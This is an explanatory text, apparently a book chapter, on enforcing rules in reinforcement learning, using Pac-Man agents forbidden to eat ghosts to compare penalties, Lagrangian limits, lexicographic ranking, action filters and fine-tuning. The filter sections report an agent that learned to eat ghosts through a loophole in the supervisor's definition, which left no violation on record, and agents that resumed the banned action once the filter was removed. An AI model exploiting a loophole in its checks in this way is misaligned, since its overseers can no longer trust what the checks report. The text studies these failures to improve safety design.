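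In *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation for SafePO, a software library for this kind of training, the multiplier λ starts at 0.001, with a step size of 0.035 and a limit of 25. The program computes one advantage for reward and another for cost, subtracts λ times the cost advantage from the reward advantage, and divides by 1 + λ so that a large λ does not make the policy updates enormous. These defaults would work badly for Pac-Man. If the agent eats 2.71 ghosts too many per game, the plain rule raises λ by 0.035 × 2.71 ≈ 0.095 points per round, so λ takes almost 1,800 rounds to reach 168 points. Spoor and colleagues avoid the problem by rescaling the two gradients so that a multiplier of 1 gives reward and cost equal weight in every task.

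### One ghost per game

Suppose only two policies exist, with the averages of the score-only and vegan DQN agents from the penalty experiments. The hunter scores 1,490 and eats 3.71 ghosts per game. The abstainer scores 869 and eats 0.009. The hunter earns 621 more points by eating 3.701 more ghosts, so the two are equally good when the price per ghost is

621 / 3.701 ≈ 168 points

If the designer allows one ghost per game, neither policy is right. The hunter breaks the limit, and the abstainer leaves almost all of the allowance unused. The best solution is to draw one of the two at random before each game, using the hunter with probability q:

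3.71q + 0.009(1 − q) = 1, so q ≈ 0.27

This mixture scores 869 + 0.268 × 621 ≈ 1,035 points on average, 166 more than the abstainer.

The Lagrangian gives the same figure. When the multiplier λ is low, the agent's best policy is to hunt, and L is 1,490 − 2.71λ, which falls as λ rises. When λ is high, the best policy is to abstain, and L is 869 + 0.991λ, which rises with λ. L is lowest where the two lines cross, at λ = 168, and its value there is 1,035. At that point, allowing one more ghost per game would raise the best achievable score by λ, or 168 points.

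A fixed penalty cannot produce the mixture. At 167 points per ghost the agent always hunts, and at 169 it always abstains. At exactly the break-even penalty, every mixture earns the same total, so the reward gives the agent no reason to choose 27% over 5% or 90%. The IBM agent showed a similar jump, going from eating many ghosts to almost none as its designers adjusted a single weight. The full game has other policies between these two, so some fixed penalties can lead the agent to eat an intermediate number of ghosts. But a limit that falls between the numbers eaten under two of these policies still requires a mixture.

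### Why the price oscillates

In the example, the training loop finds the right penalty λ but never settles on it. Suppose λ starts at 0, η is 10, and the agent switches to its best policy as soon as λ changes. In each round of hunting, the agent exceeds the limit by 2.71 ghosts, so λ rises by 27.1. After seven rounds λ is 189.7, and the agent abstains. Each round of abstaining lowers λ by 9.9, so after three rounds it is 160.0 and the agent hunts again.

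This continues indefinitely, with one round of hunting for every two or three of abstaining. In the long run, the agent hunts in 0.991 / 3.701 of the rounds, or 27%, which is exactly the mixture needed to meet the limit on average over training. But the final policy eats either 3.71 ghosts per game or almost none. A designer could save copies of the policy during training and draw one at random before each game, though few people would want to deploy an agent that behaves so differently from one game to the next.

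A more responsive multiplier would not help by itself. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so its minimum is at λ = 0 if the policy is under the limit and at the highest permitted λ if it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this response "bang-bang" and replace the linear function with one whose minimum can lie between these extremes. The resulting agents met their limits on average in all six settings tested.

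A neural network's policy changes gradually, so the agent would drift between hunting ghosts and abstaining rather than jump. The delay is another cause of oscillation, because the penalty has already changed by the time the agent has learned to respond to it.

### A limit of zero

A limit on the average number of ghosts eaten per game allows individual games to exceed it. With a limit of 0.01, the agent may eat one ghost in every 100th game, or all four in every 400th. The mixture above averages one ghost per game, but the agent eats nearly four in 27% of games. A designer who means "never more than one ghost in any game" has to define the cost differently, for example as 1 for each game in which Pac-Man eats two or more. A limit on the average is equivalent to a limit on every game only when the limit is zero. The number of ghosts eaten can't be negative, so the average is zero only if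 the agent practically never eats one.

But a limit of zero causes trouble in training because the multiplier can never fall. It rises with every ghost eaten and stays the same after a perfect round. If the agent settles at 0.009 ghosts per game and η is 10, the multiplier rises by 0.09 per round. According to Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a multiplier that never stops growing is often a sign that the constraint cannot be met. That may well be true in Pac-Man, where a scared ghost can walk into the player. The multiplier would eventually grow so large that the agent gives up useful play to avoid the last few accidents.

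*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) makes the usual assumption that some policy stays strictly below the limit. That assumption fails when the limit is zero, because no policy can eat fewer than zero ghosts. Without it, there may be no finite penalty that makes the agent comply. For a finite game that has a fully compliant policy, however, the theorem on the smallest sufficient penalty guarantees that a finite penalty is enough.

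The practical solution is to set a small positive limit and cap the multiplier. Compliance is then hard to measure. An agent that eats 0.009 ghosts per game has about a 40% chance of eating none in a batch of 100 games. The multiplier would fall after such a batch and rise after a batch with two ghosts eaten, even though the agent had not changed. Using larger batches or averaging over many rounds reduces this noise but slows the multiplier's response.

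Under any limit, the agent will also commit violations during training. The multiplier usually starts near zero, so the agent first learns to hunt ghosts, and the penalty rises only because it has eaten them. Belouadah and colleagues found that starting values as high as 0.1 made agents overcautious early on and lowered their returns. Violations during training do no harm in a simulated game, but for a robot learning in a real building, the limit would offer no protection until training was well under way.

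### Keeping each update within the limit

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and others introduced in 2017, tries to keep the policy within the limit at every update. The program first predicts how a small change to the policy would affect the score and the number of violations. It then picks the change that most improves the score while keeping the predicted violations within the limit and the new policy close to the old one, since the predictions are reliable only for small changes.

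Suppose the limit is one ghost per game and the agent eats an average of 1.2. The next update must have a predicted reduction of at least 0.2 ghosts per game. If no sufficiently small change would achieve that, the program temporarily ignores the score and reduces violations as fast as it can. The method takes a lot of computation for large networks because it must estimate how sensitive the policy is to changes in all of its parameters together. Its predictions are also approximate, so the agent can still exceed the limit.

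### Damping the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier responds to the sum of all past excesses. If the limit is one ghost and the agent eats three, two and then one in successive rounds, the excesses are 2, 1 and 0, and their running total is 2, 3 and 3. The multiplier is therefore at its highest when the agent reaches the limit, and it pushes the agent well below that limit.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed a remedy from control engineering in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). A PID controller, the kind used in many thermostats, combines three signals:

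λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (accumulated excess) + K_D × (latest rise in violations)

With K_I at 20 and the other two constants at zero, the penalties in the example are 40, 60 and 60. Raising K_P to 40 changes them to 120, 100 and 60, so the penalty starts higher and is already falling as the agent approaches the limit. The last term, which is zero here, raises the penalty when violations begin to increase, before many have accumulated.

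*CSPO* adds a different correction, which applies only when the agent is over the limit. The more a small change in the policy would affect violations, the weaker the correction, to avoid overshooting. Belouadah and colleagues compared the method with eleven others on nine tasks for simulated robots. In the four navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incurs a cost in unsafe areas, with a cost limit of 25 per episode. The table gives the average return late in training, with the average cost in brackets.

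| Task | PPO with multiplier | PPO with PID multiplier | CPO | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goals | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 22.6 (26.9) | 23.8 (23.7) |
| Point robot, buttons | 9.1 (24.1) | 1.4 (24.0) | 7.0 (25.0) | 10.2 (24.4) |
| Car, goals | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 26.7 (27.4) | 27.1 (24.0) |
| Car, buttons | 0.5 (25.8) | −1.4 (32.7) | 0.9 (33.3) | 0.7 (23.4) |

*CSPO* was the only one of these four methods to stay under the limit on all four tasks, and it also stayed under it on the five walking and swimming tasks. It did not always earn the most reward. With a simulated half-cheetah, *CSPO* earned 2,008, while the PID multiplier earned 2,798 and also stayed under the limit.

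On the point robot's goal task, PPO with an ordinary multiplier exceeded the limit in about 112 of 500 training epochs and took 7.1 epochs on average to get back under it. With *CSPO*, the agent exceeded the limit in 66 epochs and took 3.1 on average to get back under. The PID multiplier reduced the average recovery time slightly compared with the ordinary multiplier, to 6.5 epochs, but exceeded the limit in more epochs, about 144.

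Spoor and colleagues, however, found no consistently best method when they compared a fixed multiplier, chosen from a sweep of 25 values, with the ordinary and PID updates. They used eight tasks with two limits each, and ran each combination ten times. The average final cost exceeded the limit in 4 of the 16 cases with the ordinary update and in 7 with each of the other two methods. On the point robot's goal task with a limit of 10, the PID version had an average cost of 27.5.

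Costs also varied widely between runs, even when their average was within the limit. For the half-cheetah with a limit of 25, the PID agents' average cost was 16.8 with a standard deviation of 28.3, so some agents must have been far over the limit. Spoor and colleagues ask whether designers should train with a stricter limit than they need.

The results of these comparisons depend heavily on settings. On the point robot's goal task with a limit of 25, the PID agents earned 24.7 in one study and 6.4 in the other. Spoor and colleagues used larger networks, trained for longer and set K_D to zero, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the multiplier. *LOCU* (2026) found that with several constraints at once, PID multipliers were stable only within a narrow range of settings. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller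 with one that also estimates outside disturbances and includes the ordinary and PID updates as special cases. None of this tests the vegan rule directly, since the lowest limit in Spoor and colleagues' comparison was 10.

### Ranking violations above score

A designer can avoid weighting violations against score by ranking the two goals lexicographically, as Alcaraz's remedies for norm avoidance do. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* applied this method to vegan Pac-Man, ranking the avoidance of violations above score. The agent learns one set of Q-values for score and another for violations, where each violation gives a reward of −p and everything else gives 0. In each state, it finds the actions with the highest Q-value for violations and picks the one among them with the highest Q-value for score.

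Suppose a scared ghost stands to the east and p is 1.

| Action | Q-value for violations | Q-value for score |
|---|---|---|
| East | −1.2 | 270 |
| West | −0.2 | 60 |
| North | −0.2 | 40 |

The agent discards East and then chooses West over North. If p were 1,000, the middle column would be −1,200, −200 and −200, and the agent would still choose West. If the designer instead subtracted violations from the score, the agent would choose East at any penalty below 210.

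The size of the penalty p never affects which action the agent chooses. Let N(s, a) be the smallest expected discounted number of violations the agent can achieve after taking action a in state s. Every violation contributes −p, so the Q-value for violations is −p × N(s, a). Because p is positive, the actions with the highest Q-value are those with the lowest N(s, a). The agent therefore keeps the same actions at every penalty, and then chooses the same one among them by score.

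In a small maze with one ghost and 11 pellets, an agent trained on the score alone ate 0.851 ghosts per game and won 68.5% of its games. The ranked agent won 82% and ate 0.142 ghosts per game, so about one game in seven still included a violation. An agent that used a weighted sum of the two sets of Q-values learned exactly the same policy as the ranked agent. With ranking, the designer did not have to choose a weight, but the agent was no more compliant than with the weighted sum.

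### When every useful action carries some risk

In the larger maze, the ranked agent never left its starting position. It couldn't eat a ghost without first eating a power pellet, so staying there guaranteed no violations, while collecting pellets might eventually lead it to eat a ghost by accident. To a ranked agent, any difference in expected violations outweighs any difference in score. If leaving the start means an average of 0.009 ghosts eaten and 869 points, and staying means no ghosts and no points, it stays. If the agent instead lost a fixed number of points for each ghost, it would stay only if that penalty were nearly 100,000 points or more.

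Estimation errors make this worse. In the larger maze the agent has to approximate its Q-values, and two approximate values are almost never equal. If the estimates for West and North were −0.2000 and −0.1999, the agent would go north even if going west would score far more.

Schiehl (2023), in *Normative Compliance in Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Agents*, addressed this by adding a tolerance, following earlier work by Skalse and others. The agent keeps every action whose Q-value for violations is within τ (tau) of the best, and chooses among those by score. A tolerance of 0.02 would let Pac-Man leave the start. The tolerance applies to each move rather than to the whole game, so over 100 moves the allowances could add up to as many as two ghosts. The size of the penalty also matters again, because a tolerance of 0.02 means 0.02 ghosts when p is 1 but only 0.00002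 when p is 1,000.

In the small maze, Schiehl trained five deep Q-networks with the ranking, and in 5,000 test games they ate a total of six ghosts. They won 95% of their games and scored 545 on average, where the maximum without eating the ghost was 599. They did break the rule while learning. The best agent's violations rose steeply in its first 2,000 training games, then fell almost to zero.

In the larger maze, the same kind of agent won 3% of its games and ate 1,188 ghosts in 1,000 games, more than the 1,080 eaten by an agent trained only on the score. The score-only agent won just 17% of its games, so the networks and the short training of 9,000 games probably caused much of the failure. The tolerance may also have contributed, because it grew from 0.1 to 1 during training. Each violation counted as 1, so by the end an action that led to eating one extra ghost could have passed the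 test. But the small-maze agents had the same tolerance and ate hardly any ghosts, so the tolerance can't be the full explanation.

Schiehl also built a maze in which Pac-Man cannot win. It has no pellets, a ghost at each end, and a power pellet next to each ghost. Moving either way means eating a power pellet and then a ghost, and staying put lets the ghosts close in and kill Pac-Man. The rules forbade eating either ghost but treated eating the orange one as the less serious violation. The ranked agent stayed put in every test game. When Schiehl removed that option, it ate the orange ghost every time. A designer who ranks the goals must accept that the agent will give up any amount of score to avoid a violation, and that it will still look for the mildest violation when it cannot avoid one.

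### The dispute over limits and penalties

Ramirez and colleagues argue that designers should stop using fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements. Their paper is about deep learning in general, and they raise three objections to these penalties.

First, a fixed penalty may be unable to reach the right answer. As an example, Ramirez and colleagues look for the x between 0 and π/2 that makes cos x as small as possible while keeping sin x at or below a limit, say 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is 0.5. With a fixed penalty c, the program minimises cos x + c sin x instead. That curve bulges upward, so its lowest point is always at an end of the range. If c is below 1, the program picks π/2, which breaks the limit. If c is above 1, it picks 0, which makes cos x larger than the limit requires. A Pac-Man agent with a limit of one ghost has the same problem, except that it can mix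 its two policies. Ramirez and colleagues concede that the plain multiplier update also fails to converge on the cosine problem, but with damping it found the right answer at all eight limits they tried.

Their second objection is that finding the right penalty takes a lot of computation. In one test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. All 20 penalties tried, spread over six orders of magnitude, fell short of 70% or overshot it, whereas the multiplier method hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid. The multiplier method reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% for the closest penalty that met the requirement. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found a suitable penalty, but each attempt requires a full training run. The multiplier itself added only about 5% to the running time in this test, and less than 2% in a larger one.

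The last objection concerns accountability. An outsider can check a stated limit, and relaxing it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues also discuss the arguments for penalties. A penalty suits a preference, where the designer may not want the strict cutoff that a limit imposes. Penalties are also simple and often good enough, whereas constrained training can oscillate or diverge, and damping it adds settings to tune. An agent that meets a limit in training may also exceed it afterwards. Ramirez and colleagues accept the point about preferences, but reply that "good enough" is not the same as meeting a requirement, that the underlying problem is just as hard with penalties, and that compliance learned through penalties may also fail to last after training.

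The first objection is weak for vegan Pac-Man because the limit is zero, and a large enough penalty leads to zero violations. In the cosine problem, too, every penalty above 1 gives the right answer if the limit is zero. The second objection is also weaker than usual. Neufeld and colleagues trained 500 agents to choose their penalty, but a wide range of penalties worked about equally well. A multiplier might have reached a large enough penalty in one run, but with a limit of zero it could not have lowered a penalty that was too high.

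The objection about accountability does apply. Neufeld and colleagues compared penalties using a formula that valued each spared ghost at about 4,490 points, but readers have to work out that figure from a weight of 10. If they had instead set a limit of one ghost in 100 games, anyone could have checked the result. Their DQN and PPO agents would both have met the limit, and the DQN agents would have been chosen because they scored 30 points more.

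## Blocking the action

An agent trained with a penalty or a limit can still eat a ghost when its estimates are wrong, because nothing blocks the move. An action filter removes forbidden moves from the agent's options before it chooses, without changing its estimates.

### Masks, shields and supervisors

The simplest filter is a mask, a list that marks each move as open or closed in the current state. An agent with Q-values picks the open move with the highest value. For an agent with a policy network, the program changes the network's scores for the moves before converting them into probabilities. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four moves that have equal scores, so each has a probability of 25%. To mask one, the program replaces its score with a huge negative number, such as −100 million. Its probability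 drops to practically zero, and the other three rise to 33% each.

The mask also affects what the network learns. Suppose the agent makes one of the open moves and earns a point. Without a mask, the update raises that move's score by 0.75 and lowers the other three by 0.25 each (times the learning rate). With the mask, it raises the chosen move's score by 0.67, lowers the two other open moves by 0.33 each, and leaves the masked move's score unchanged, so the network doesn't learn whether the masked move is good or bad.

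A shield decides which moves to block by using a model of the environment to work out how likely each move is to lead to a violation, possibly many steps later. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to connect a shield to an agent. A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe moves, and a post-posed shield lets the agent choose and then replaces an unsafe choice. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), the shield blocks a move if its probability of leading to a violation exceeds that of the safest move by more than a threshold δ (delta). The toolkit in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes the risk of every move in every state once, before training starts.

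A normative supervisor instead derives the forbidden moves from written rules while the agent plays. It uses a theorem prover, a program that draws logical conclusions from facts and rules. Because it repeats the derivation at every step, the designer can change a rule without retraining the agent or recomputing a shield. It doesn't need a model of how the ghosts move, but it checks only one move ahead. In the tests reported in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022), the prover rarely had more than 50 rules to process and took about a millisecond per decision. Neufeld later reduced the computation needed during play by computing the prover's answers in advance.

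### One decision next to a scared ghost

Suppose Pac-Man is at (2, 3) and a scared ghost is two cells to the east, at (4, 3). The agent's Q-values are 70 for East and 60 for West. The game sends the supervisor the positions, the ghosts' condition and the list of legal moves. Going east would bring Pac-Man within one cell of the scared ghost, so under the cautious definition East counts as eating it. From this and the rule against eating ghosts, the prover derives that East is forbidden. The supervisor removes East, and the agent goes west.

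Sometimes the supervisor would have to remove every move. In a case that Neufeld and colleagues recorded, one scared ghost was directly east of Pac-Man and the other was just around a corner to the northwest. Pac-Man could go east, go west or stop, and each move might have led to eating a ghost. In such cases the supervisor looks for the least bad option. It scores each move by assuming the move is required, counting the rules that agree with it and subtracting the number that conflict with it. All three moves got the same score, so the supervisor allowed them all and the agent chose by Q-value. When the designers added a rule that Pac-Man must stand still if it eats a ghost, only Stop remained.

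Counting rule violations does not account for how likely each one is. In a made-up example, the chance of eating a ghost is 90% for East, 50% for West and 40% for Stop. The supervisor treats these moves as equally bad, and an agent that has learned to hunt will probably go east. A probabilistic shield with δ at 0.05 would allow only Stop. It always allows at least one move, since the safest one always passes. A shield that only labels moves safe or unsafe can block every move, in which case *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) has it hand control to a default policy.

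### The supervisor in Pac-Man

In the first test in 2021, Neufeld and colleagues added the supervisor to an agent that had already learned to hunt ghosts. Over 100 games, the average number of ghosts eaten per game fell from 1.70 to zero, and the agent's win rate rose from 87% to 92%. In 2022, they trained the agents for longer and tested them over 1,000 games. The "safe" agent in the table is the one that can't tell scared ghosts from dangerous ones.

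| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, no filter | 90.9% | 1,608 | 1.74 |
| Hungry, filtered | 90.7% | 1,210 | 0.043 |
| Safe, no filter | 90.5% | 1,208 | 0.067 |
| Safe, filtered | 91.4% | 1,217 | 0.020 |

The record was no longer perfect in the longer test. In nearly all the violations, Pac-Man was caught between two scared ghosts with no other way out. Neufeld and colleagues proved that in this maze the supervisor runs out of compliant moves only in that situation or when Pac-Man is in a dead end with a ghost at the entrance. Two ghosts can't block every exit of a junction that has three or more.

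The hungry agent's score fell by 398 points, about 339 of which had come from eating ghosts. The win rate hardly changed, so most of the other 59 points must have been lost to extra steps. The agent probably spent those steps near ghosts that it wasn't allowed to eat.

### Why blocking a planned move leads to bad play

The filter did much more damage in the small maze where *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* tested the ranking method. One agent learned from the score alone and the other from the score and violations. Each trained for 9,000 games, then played 1,000 with the filter and 1,000 without it.

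| Training | Filter in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Score only | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Score and violations | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Score and violations | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

Filtering the score-only agent eliminated ghost-eating but reduced its score by 417 points. The lost ghosts account for 170 of these. Another 219 come from losing more games, because the agent got worse at staying alive. Each percentage point of win rate is worth 10 points.

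Blocking the action can leave the agent stuck near a scared ghost, because its Q-values still include the points for eating it. Suppose the ghost stays still three cells to the east, γ is 0.9, and the best alternative to moving east is worth 60 points. Eating the ghost on the third move is worth 200 × 0.9² = 162 points now, so the agent steps east. With the ghost two cells away, moving east is worth 180, but the supervisor forbids it. The agent steps back west, where moving east is allowed again and worth 162. It can go back and forth like this until the ghost stops being scared, which leaves the agent near a dangerous ghost.

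The agent may also get stuck. Neufeld and colleagues tried a stricter rule in the larger maze that also kept the hungry agent off the power pellets. Winning was still possible, but the agent won only 13.9% of its games. When the rule blocked its top-ranked move, the next was sometimes Stop, and the agent stayed where it was until something changed or a ghost caught it. It could also get trapped in more places, because it would not step on a power pellet even to avoid losing.

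The 2022 paper on the small maze compares this to a self-driving car that reaches the entrance to a private road before learning that it may not drive through. The car has to turn around, although it could have planned a legal route from the start. Neufeld adds that if the road leading there is one-way, the car can't legally turn around either, so it will break a rule whatever it does.

An agent trained on violations has already learned to avoid breaking the rule, so the filter seldom has to block its moves. In the small maze, that agent ate one ghost in 1,000 filtered games. It did so by landing on the power pellet at the same moment as the ghost, which the cautious definition allows.

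### Training with the filter on

Keeping the filter on from the first training game can also get the agent to plan around the rule, because the agent then learns the value of each move when it can't eat ghosts. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried this in the same small maze and tested the agents with the filter on and off.

| Rule enforced in training | Filter in play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
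|---|---|---|---|---|
| No eating ghosts | Yes | 80.5% | 417 | 0.138 |
| No eating ghosts | No | 54.8% | 223 | 0.478 |
| No eating ghosts or power pellets | Yes | 81.2% | 401 | 0 |
| No eating ghosts or power pellets | No | 58.3% | 226 | 0.302 |

The agent trained with the filter on played far better than the one that got its filter only after training, which won 46.6% of its games. But it still ate 0.138 ghosts per game, and the supervisor recorded no violations. The agent had learned to deliberately meet ghosts on the power pellet. This is a rare accident for an agent that gets its filter late, but one that trains under the filter has thousands of games in which to discover that it is the only way to earn the 200 points for eating a ghost. The second rule prevented this, and the agent then ate no ghosts and won about as often.

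Filtering from the start also means the agent commits few violations while it learns. In one test of the 2026 shielding toolkit, an agent had to avoid slipping into lava. Shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 earned high rewards early and seldom fell in. The unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. In another test, the unshielded agent never learned to escape an adversary that was chasing it.

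Masks can also speed up learning when most moves are useless. Huang and Ontañón trained PPO agents to gather resources in a small strategy game. Masked agents reached the target score of 40 on all four map sizes. Agents that lost points for invalid moves could reach it on the smallest map, but scored 1 or less on the others. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how this can happen. When a network learns to avoid a move where it is useless, it also becomes less likely to make that move in places it hasn't reached yet. In the survival game Craftax, the probability of going down a staircase fell from about 2% to below 0.01% before the agent had made much use of staircases. This is less of a problem in Pac-Man, which has only five actions, all useful most of the time.

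### Lifting the filter

The agents trained under a filter went back to eating ghosts when Neufeld switched it off. They store each Q-value separately, and every Q-value starts at 0. An agent never makes a blocked move, so it never updates that move's value. For example, Pac-Man might be in a bad position where the agent has learned values of −40 for West and −60 for North, and the filter has always blocked East. East still has its initial value of 0, which is the highest of the three, so once the filter is gone, the agent goes east and eats the ghost.

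In the larger maze, the hungry agent ate 0.042 ghosts per game with the filter on and 1.53 with it off, nearly as many as an agent that had never had a filter. During training, the agent was sometimes trapped and had to eat a ghost, and it collected the 200 points each time. Neufeld blames these rewards for the ghost-eating after the filter was lifted. Because this agent computes its Q-values from shared features, eating a few ghosts raises the value of eating them everywhere in the maze. Neufeld and colleagues had already suggested withholding the points for ghosts eaten in violation of the rules.

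Huang and Ontañón had earlier found a milder effect when they removed the masks after training. The average score fell from 40 to 33.5 on the smallest map and to about 17 on the two largest. They concluded that the agents could still behave usefully to some extent. But an invalid move in their game only wastes time, whereas the blocked move in Pac-Man is worth 200 points.

In Craftax, the best masked agent trained by Zabounidis and colleagues scored 45.6 with its mask and −0.9 without it. The network represented situations where a move was valid almost the same way as situations where it wasn't, because the mask had always made the distinction. They solved this by also training the network to predict which moves were valid. Without the real mask, the agent used its own predictions as a mask and scored 43.2, about the same as an agent trained without any mask. A Pac-Man agent could similarly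 learn to predict which moves the supervisor would forbid, but it would still rely on a filter, now built into the agent.

A more obvious remedy is to punish the agent whenever it tries a blocked move. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested this by deducting 100 points for each blocked move in a game where the agent controls a snake and has to cut off an enemy snake. With the shield on, all the shielded agents learned better than the unshielded one. But with the shield off, the agent that had trained without one did best, and the 100-point penalty didn't change that. One possible reason is that the agent loses points for moves that could lead to a collision later, so it gets no clear signal about which moves cause one.

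A designer can also remove the filter gradually. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) suggests applying it at each step with a probability that shrinks over time. Forbidden moves then occasionally get through, and the agent learns from the bad results. For vegan Pac-Man, this would work only with a penalty for eating ghosts. Without one, the first ghost the agent ate would earn it 200 points, and it would learn to eat more.

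### What a filter guarantees

While a filter is running, the agent can't make a move that the filter marks as forbidden, unless every move is forbidden. This is true for any policy, even an untrained one, and for rules that the agent can't learn. In one test, the rule allowed the agent to eat only blue ghosts, but its features didn't distinguish them from orange ones. An agent trained on violations avoided both colours, while one trained on the score and then filtered ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game and no orange ones.

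The guarantee holds only when the filter's labels are correct. Occasional mistakes matter more here than with a penalty, because a filter acts on every label. Suppose the detector misses a scared ghost 1% of the time, independently at each step. An agent that still tries to eat the ghost on 20 consecutive moves has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of succeeding. An agent that has learned not to try would hardly be affected. False alarms also do harm, because the filter then removes moves that may be both safe and the best available.

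The filter also has to check far enough ahead. The supervisor doesn't stop Pac-Man from walking into a corridor between two scared ghosts, because no single step into it counts as eating. A shield can predict the danger, but only if its model of the ghosts is accurate and small enough to compute. The model can mostly leave out the ordinary pellets, which have little to do with whether Pac-Man eats a ghost. In the 90-cell maze from the penalty experiments, Pac-Man and the two ghosts then have at most 90³ = 729,000 combinations of positions. The possible scare times and remaining power pellets multiply that number, but it remains tiny compared with the 36 million billion patterns of pellets. The small risks that δ allows at each step can add up over a game, as with the tolerance in the ranking method.

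A filter can't help once every move leads to a violation, so the agent has to avoid such positions, which it can learn to do in training. Over 1,000 games in the larger maze, the agent ate 43 ghosts with the filter alone, 34 with training on violations alone, and 21 with both. The difference between 43 and 34 could easily be chance.

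## Removing the action from a trained policy

A filter stops a hunting agent from eating ghosts but leaves its estimates unchanged, so the agent starts eating ghosts again when the filter is removed. To remove the habit, the designer has to change the policy. This is harder than training an agent from the start not to eat ghosts, because much of the hunting agent's play already depends on eating them.

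### Habits that lead up to the ghost

To eat a ghost, the agent goes out of its way for a power pellet, eats it, and then moves toward the ghost. A penalty for eating the ghost applies only to the last move. The earlier moves still have the high Q-values the agent learned when they led to 200 points, and those values fall only as the agent updates them.

An example with made-up numbers has four positions in a row. Pac-Man can head for a power pellet in the first, eat it in the second, approach the scared ghost in the third, and eat the ghost in the fourth. In each position it can instead leave and collect ordinary pellets, which is worth 60 points. The discount factor γ is 0.9, the position after eating the ghost is also worth 60, and there is no penalty for steps. Eating the ghost is then worth 200 + 0.9 × 60 = 254, and each earlier move is worth 0.9 times the one after it.

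The designer now adds a penalty of 1,000 per ghost, which makes eating worth −746. In each sweep, the agent updates its estimate for each of the four moves once, replacing it with a new one computed from the previous sweep's values.

| Sweeps completed | Head for power pellet | Eat power pellet | Approach ghost | Eat ghost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 185 | 206 | 229 | 254 |
| 1 | 185 | 206 | 229 | −746 |
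| 2 | 185 | 206 | 54 | −746 |
| 3 | 185 | 54 | 54 | −746 |
| 4 | 54 | 54 | 54 | −746 |

After one sweep, the agent no longer eats the ghost, but it still fetches the power pellet and chases the ghost to the last cell before turning away. It takes three more sweeps for the agent to stop going after the pellet and the ghost.

The −746 does not affect the values of earlier positions, because an agent that reaches the fourth position can still leave for 60 points. Approaching the ghost is therefore worth 0.9 × 60 = 54, only 6 points less than leaving at once, and many learned estimates have a larger error than that. The agent may therefore keep approaching ghosts, and a scared ghost that moves at random will sometimes walk into it.

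Real agents correct only part of the error at each update. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of eating drops below 60 after three ghosts. The value of approaching starts at 229 and moves toward a target of 54, so it takes about 32 updates to fall below 60. A designer who counts only the ghosts eaten would think the problem solved long before the agent stops chasing them.

Policy-gradient agents have another difficulty, because a confident policy seldom tries other moves. If the hunter eats the ghost 99% of the time, it tries something else only once in 100 visits. Its policy also changes slowly. For each point of advantage, an update changes the score of a move chosen 25% of the time by 0.75 (times the learning rate), but that of a move chosen 99% of the time by only 0.01. Once the agent expects the penalty, eating the ghost turns out about as well as its average move in that position.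 The advantage of eating is then close to zero, and the agent learns mainly from the rare occasions when it does something else.

A DQN agent can start leaving ghosts alone without having tried it recently, because the estimated value of eating them only has to fall below that of leaving them. But its estimate for leaving them may be poor. An agent trained to eat ghosts has rarely left one it could catch, and when it did, it usually ate one later, so the estimate includes the reward for those later ghosts.

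Finally, a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so a penalty for eating ghosts in one corridor can lower the value of eating them in every corridor. But the penalty can also make the agent worse at escaping dangerous ghosts if it changes weights that help with both escaping and detecting nearby scared ghosts. Researchers call this overwriting of earlier learning catastrophic forgetting. Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Unlearning*, attribute it mainly to a shift in the inputs that the agent trains on. Starting every new training game next to a scared ghost would create such a shift.

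### Training again from scratch

A new agent has no ghost-eating behavior to unlearn. The vegan DQN agents that Neufeld and colleagues trained with penalties from the start ate almost no ghosts, and at the speed they report, each took less than 40 minutes to train on one processor core. In Pac-Man, a designer who already knows a good penalty has little reason to do anything other than train a new agent with it.

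The old policy is worth keeping when training takes weeks, when the original training environment is no longer available, or when the agent is already deployed. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) give the example of a self-driving car that obeys every traffic rule but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Someone then adds a rule about cyclists, and the car needs to follow it before a new policy is ready.

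### Fine-tuning with a penalty

Continuing to train the hunter with a penalty for each ghost it eats takes less computation. The agent keeps what it has learned about mazes and pellets, and the designer can take some precautions against the problems above.

After the designer adds a penalty for eating ghosts, the DQN agent's memory of recent moves still records a reward of 199 for each ghost eaten, so the agent would go on learning from the old reward. The memory holds 100,000 moves, so the last old reward would disappear only after 100,000 new moves. The designer should empty the memory or subtract the penalty from those stored rewards.

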